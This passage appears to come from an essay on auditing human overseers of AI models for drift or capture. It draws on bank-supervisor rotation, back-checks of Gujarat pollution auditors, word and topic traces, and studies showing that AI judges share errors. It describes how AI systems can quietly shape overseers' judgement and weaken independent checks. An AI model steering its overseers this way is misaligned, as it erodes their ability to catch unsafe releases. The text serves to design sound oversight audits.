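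The panel can also reveal drift that re-scoring alone would miss. Suppose reviewers everywhere are getting stricter, and the panel's average rises by half a point. If the overseers' average stays at 6.0, they seem stable, but they may have become stricter like everyone else while the system made them more lenient by the same amount.

The calculation assumes that without the system, both groups would have changed by the same amount, though they can start at different levels. If only the overseers attended a workshop in June, and it lowered their scores by 0.6 points, the workshop would account for the entire estimate.

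Nobody can check this assumption directly, but choosing at random who gets the system makes it much safer. If random assignment is impossible, the auditor can have both groups score cases several times before the system arrives. If the groups' average scores moved together during that period, it is more plausible that they would have continued to do so without the system.

Zhang and colleagues used the same reasoning to test an AI that proposed research ideas. After they tuned it to the researchers' first round of ratings, its new ideas seemed to do better in the second round. But the researchers also rated the unchanged human idea slightly higher in that round, and subtracting this increase eliminated the AI's apparent improvement. The increase could have been chance, so the study doesn't establish whether the AI improved.

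Finding a panel is the hard part. Experts increasingly dislike working without AI, as METR found with software developers, and the few who still work without it may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Specialists from outside the institution may lack the overseers' knowledge of its models. Panel members may also read reports that the AI helped to write, or discuss cases with people who use it. Some of the AI's influence would then reach them too, and the audit would underestimate the drift.

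An institution that hasn't yet introduced a system can avoid most of this expense by giving it to half of the team, chosen at random, six months before the rest. The other half can then serve as the panel for those six months. This test will miss any influence that takes longer to build up.

### Taking turns, as bank supervisors do

If nobody can go without AI, an institution can compare overseers who use different systems. It might randomly assign half of them to system A and half to system B, have everyone score the dated cases after three months, then swap the systems and repeat. If people's scores move towards whichever system they have just been using, the systems are influencing them. Influence from the first system may linger after the swap, so the scores from before the swap give the clearest comparison.

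Banking provides a large example of rotation among supervisors. Since the 1990s, state and federal supervisors in the United States have taken turns examining many of the same banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that the two kinds of supervisor gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. The schedule determined who examined a bank and when, so neither kind should have systematically examined the banks when they were in worse condition.

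The supervisors applied identical rules, but federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades and only 45% of the upgrades. The gap was widest in the ratings of a bank's management, which probably leave the most room for discretion. The true gap may be larger, because some banks seem to have tidied up their accounts before a federal examination.

A difference between two groups of supervisors doesn't show which group is right, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what later happened to the banks. Banks failed more often in states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones, and banks that state and federal supervisors had rated very differently were more likely to get into severe trouble later. This suggests that the lenient ratings were often too lenient.

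Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as the explanation, including the idea that supervisors go easy on banks that might later employ them. State supervisors were more lenient where local unemployment was high, apparently because they cared about the local economy, and where their agencies lacked money and skilled staff. An honest AI overseer who works closely with a model's developers, and knows how a delayed release would hurt them, might become lenient in a similar way.

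The bank study found a lasting difference between supervisors, but it didn't show drift, because the state supervisors may have been lenient from the start. Rotation also can't reveal an error that systems A and B share.

### Back-checks and the auditors of Gujarat

A back-check is a second check of the same case by someone who has no stake in the first result. The best evidence on back-checks comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants.

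About half of the plants, chosen at random, came under a new scheme. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat readings.

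The colleges also back-checked some of the plants still under the old system, whose auditors didn't know this might happen. Those auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of the plants just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%.

Duflo and colleagues measured the scheme's effect with a difference in differences, but compared auditors with back-checkers instead of comparing two dates. Under the old system, auditors' readings of all pollutants met the legal limits 28.8 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. Under the new scheme, the gap was 5.4 points. The scheme therefore reduced false reports of compliance by 23.4 points, or about 80%. Plants under the scheme also cut their pollution, probably because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports.

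The experiment can't show which part of the scheme had the largest effect, because every plant in the scheme got all the parts together. The scheme also cost more, at 45,000 rupees per audit plus the cost of back-checks, while plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average. But the old price was too low to cover the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had probably been inventing their readings.

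Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new scheme, so they evidently could measure pollution properly when they had a reason to. AI oversight is very different, because an overseer who doesn't know that her judgement has drifted can't correct it to earn a bonus. Central pay and random assignment would help if she has a motive to please the developer, for instance because it employs her, but they won't remove a habit of thought she has picked up from its model.

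Back-checks are more widely useful because they can reveal an error even when the person who made it is unaware of it. An institution could send a random fifth of an overseer's cases, without telling the overseer which ones, to a second reviewer who has a separate employer and doesn't see the first verdict. It could then track the gap between the two sets of verdicts each quarter. A steadily widening gap is a sign that at least one of the two reviewers is drifting.

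The back-checkers in Gujarat, though, were measuring something with a true value, so two competent people who sampled the same chimney should have gotten similar numbers. Whether a model is safe to release is a judgment on which competent reviewers can reasonably disagree. The second reviewer must also be independent of the model. If she has spent the same year working with it as the overseer, she may confirm the overseer's error in good faith.

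### Traces in the overseers' own words

Overseers usually write down the reasons for their verdicts, so an institution may already have years of evidence about how their thinking has changed. An auditor can list words that a model uses far more often than people used to, then compare how often those words appear in the reasons overseers wrote before and after they began supervising the model.

People seem to adopt words that ChatGPT favours. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a 2026 review, reports that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" became abruptly more common after ChatGPT's release, in about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. One analysis attributed the rise to ChatGPT after estimating how common the words would have been without it. The review also cites an estimate that a language model had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the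 text in peer reviews at AI conferences, so some peer reviewers, who are overseers of a kind, evidently used one.

The cause is less certain in everyday speech. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in such words in unscripted conversation, but notes that some may have been growing more popular anyway and models may only have sped this up. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025), a study of students on online courses, points out that once enough people use these words themselves, the words no longer show that an AI wrote a text.

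The main weakness of word counts for an audit is that they measure vocabulary rather than judgement. A reviewer can start writing "delve" and still approve the same releases as before, or adopt the model's opinions while keeping her own style. Since word counts take little effort, they are best used to decide where to look more closely.

The topics that overseers raise are more informative. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media with a slanted autocomplete tool. A topic was more likely to appear in the finished essay if the tool had suggested it, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. Part of this link may exist because the tool based its suggestions on what people were already writing. In separate interviews, 19 writers watched replays of their own sessions.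 They had not noticed the AI's influence and felt fully in control.

An auditor could compare the risks that overseers name before and after they start using a system. Suppose a team raised 30 different kinds of risk in the year before and 18 in the year after, and nearly all of those 18 also appear in the system's own lists. The auditor should then find out why the team stopped raising the other 12. If newer models made those risks obsolete, a panel that doesn't use the system should have stopped raising them too. This is one of the few ways to notice that an overseer has stopped asking a question, which no test of her verdicts could reveal.

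### Can AI judges provide the independent comparison?

AI judges could replace a panel of people because they are cheap and don't get tired. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), one model made roughly 5,000 judgements for about six cents. However, an AI judge may share the mistakes of the AI that influenced the overseers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models grade other models' answers to difficult questions. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of the answers from one of Meta's Llama models. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right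 and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is a correlation on multiple-choice tests, and the researchers don't claim to know what causes it. If the pattern holds, AI judges will become less independent of the systems they check as both improve.

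Kohli later found similar results with nine judges from seven model families, which were asked whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they provided as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. The comparable figures for human annotators, across three sets of questions, were between 4.0 and 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never all be wrong at once. The correct answer in this test was the one most of 100 people gave, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

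Rao and Callison-Burch's judges were newer and of two different designs. Some were language models that reason before they answer, and others returned only a probability for each permitted answer. When a probability-only judge was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models made the same errors too. Rao and Callison-Burch note that mistakes in the human labels could explain some of the agreement, but it would still be unwise to treat the judgments of several AI judges as independent evidence.

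AI judges can still be useful as a fixed reference, because people change over the years but an institution can store a model and run the same version indefinitely. If overseers used to disagree with the stored judge on 20% of new cases and now disagree on 8%, either they or the cases have changed. If the judge resembles the system they work with, this growing agreement could be a sign of capture rather than improvement.

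### When drift is not capture

Overseers' standards can also change because they have learned something true or because the world has changed, so even a perfect measurement of drift doesn't prove capture.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes an unusually large example of drift without capture. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and say which is better, or that both are bad. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the public cast about 1.26 million votes on pairs in which neither model changed. The share of these votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters got stricter over time, and newcomers were stricter from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues think that better models had raised everyone's expectations.

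People's rankings were much steadier than their standards. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. An auditor can therefore ask overseers to compare two old cases as well as score each one. If all the scores fall but the order stays the same, the overseers have probably changed their general standard. If the cases the system rates as safe have moved up the order, its influence is a more likely explanation.

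Chen and colleagues also removed most of the drift by using fixed references. They used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much stricter voters had become each month, and subtracted that from each model's trend. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. In oversight, however, if the system has influenced how overseers judge every case, including the reference cases, subtracting the shared change will also remove the influence that the auditor is looking for. The auditor therefore needs people who haven't used the system as well as cases that haven't changed.

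Suppose he has both, and finds that a year with the system lowered overseers' scores for the shortcut by two points relative to the panel's. The overseers say they have learned the shortcut is harmless. He could ask them for the evidence that convinced them and give it to the panel without the system's commentary. If the panel's scores also fall by two points, the overseers probably learned something. If the scores barely change, the evidence was weaker than the overseers believed, or they know something from experience that they can't put into words.

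A stronger test uses two systems that disagree about the shortcut. If overseers randomly assigned to system A come to see it as harmless while those assigned to system B come to see it as dangerous, they can't all be learning the truth. Auditors could also plant cases in which the shortcut hides a serious fault, to check whether overseers can still tell a dangerous instance from a safe one.

The best evidence is what happens afterwards, as it was with the banks. If releases containing the shortcut cause no more trouble than others over several years, the overseers were right to lower their scores. But outcomes take years to observe, and the severe failures that oversight exists to prevent are rare, so an audit could easily find none for a few years whether the overseers had learned something or had stopped noticing the danger.
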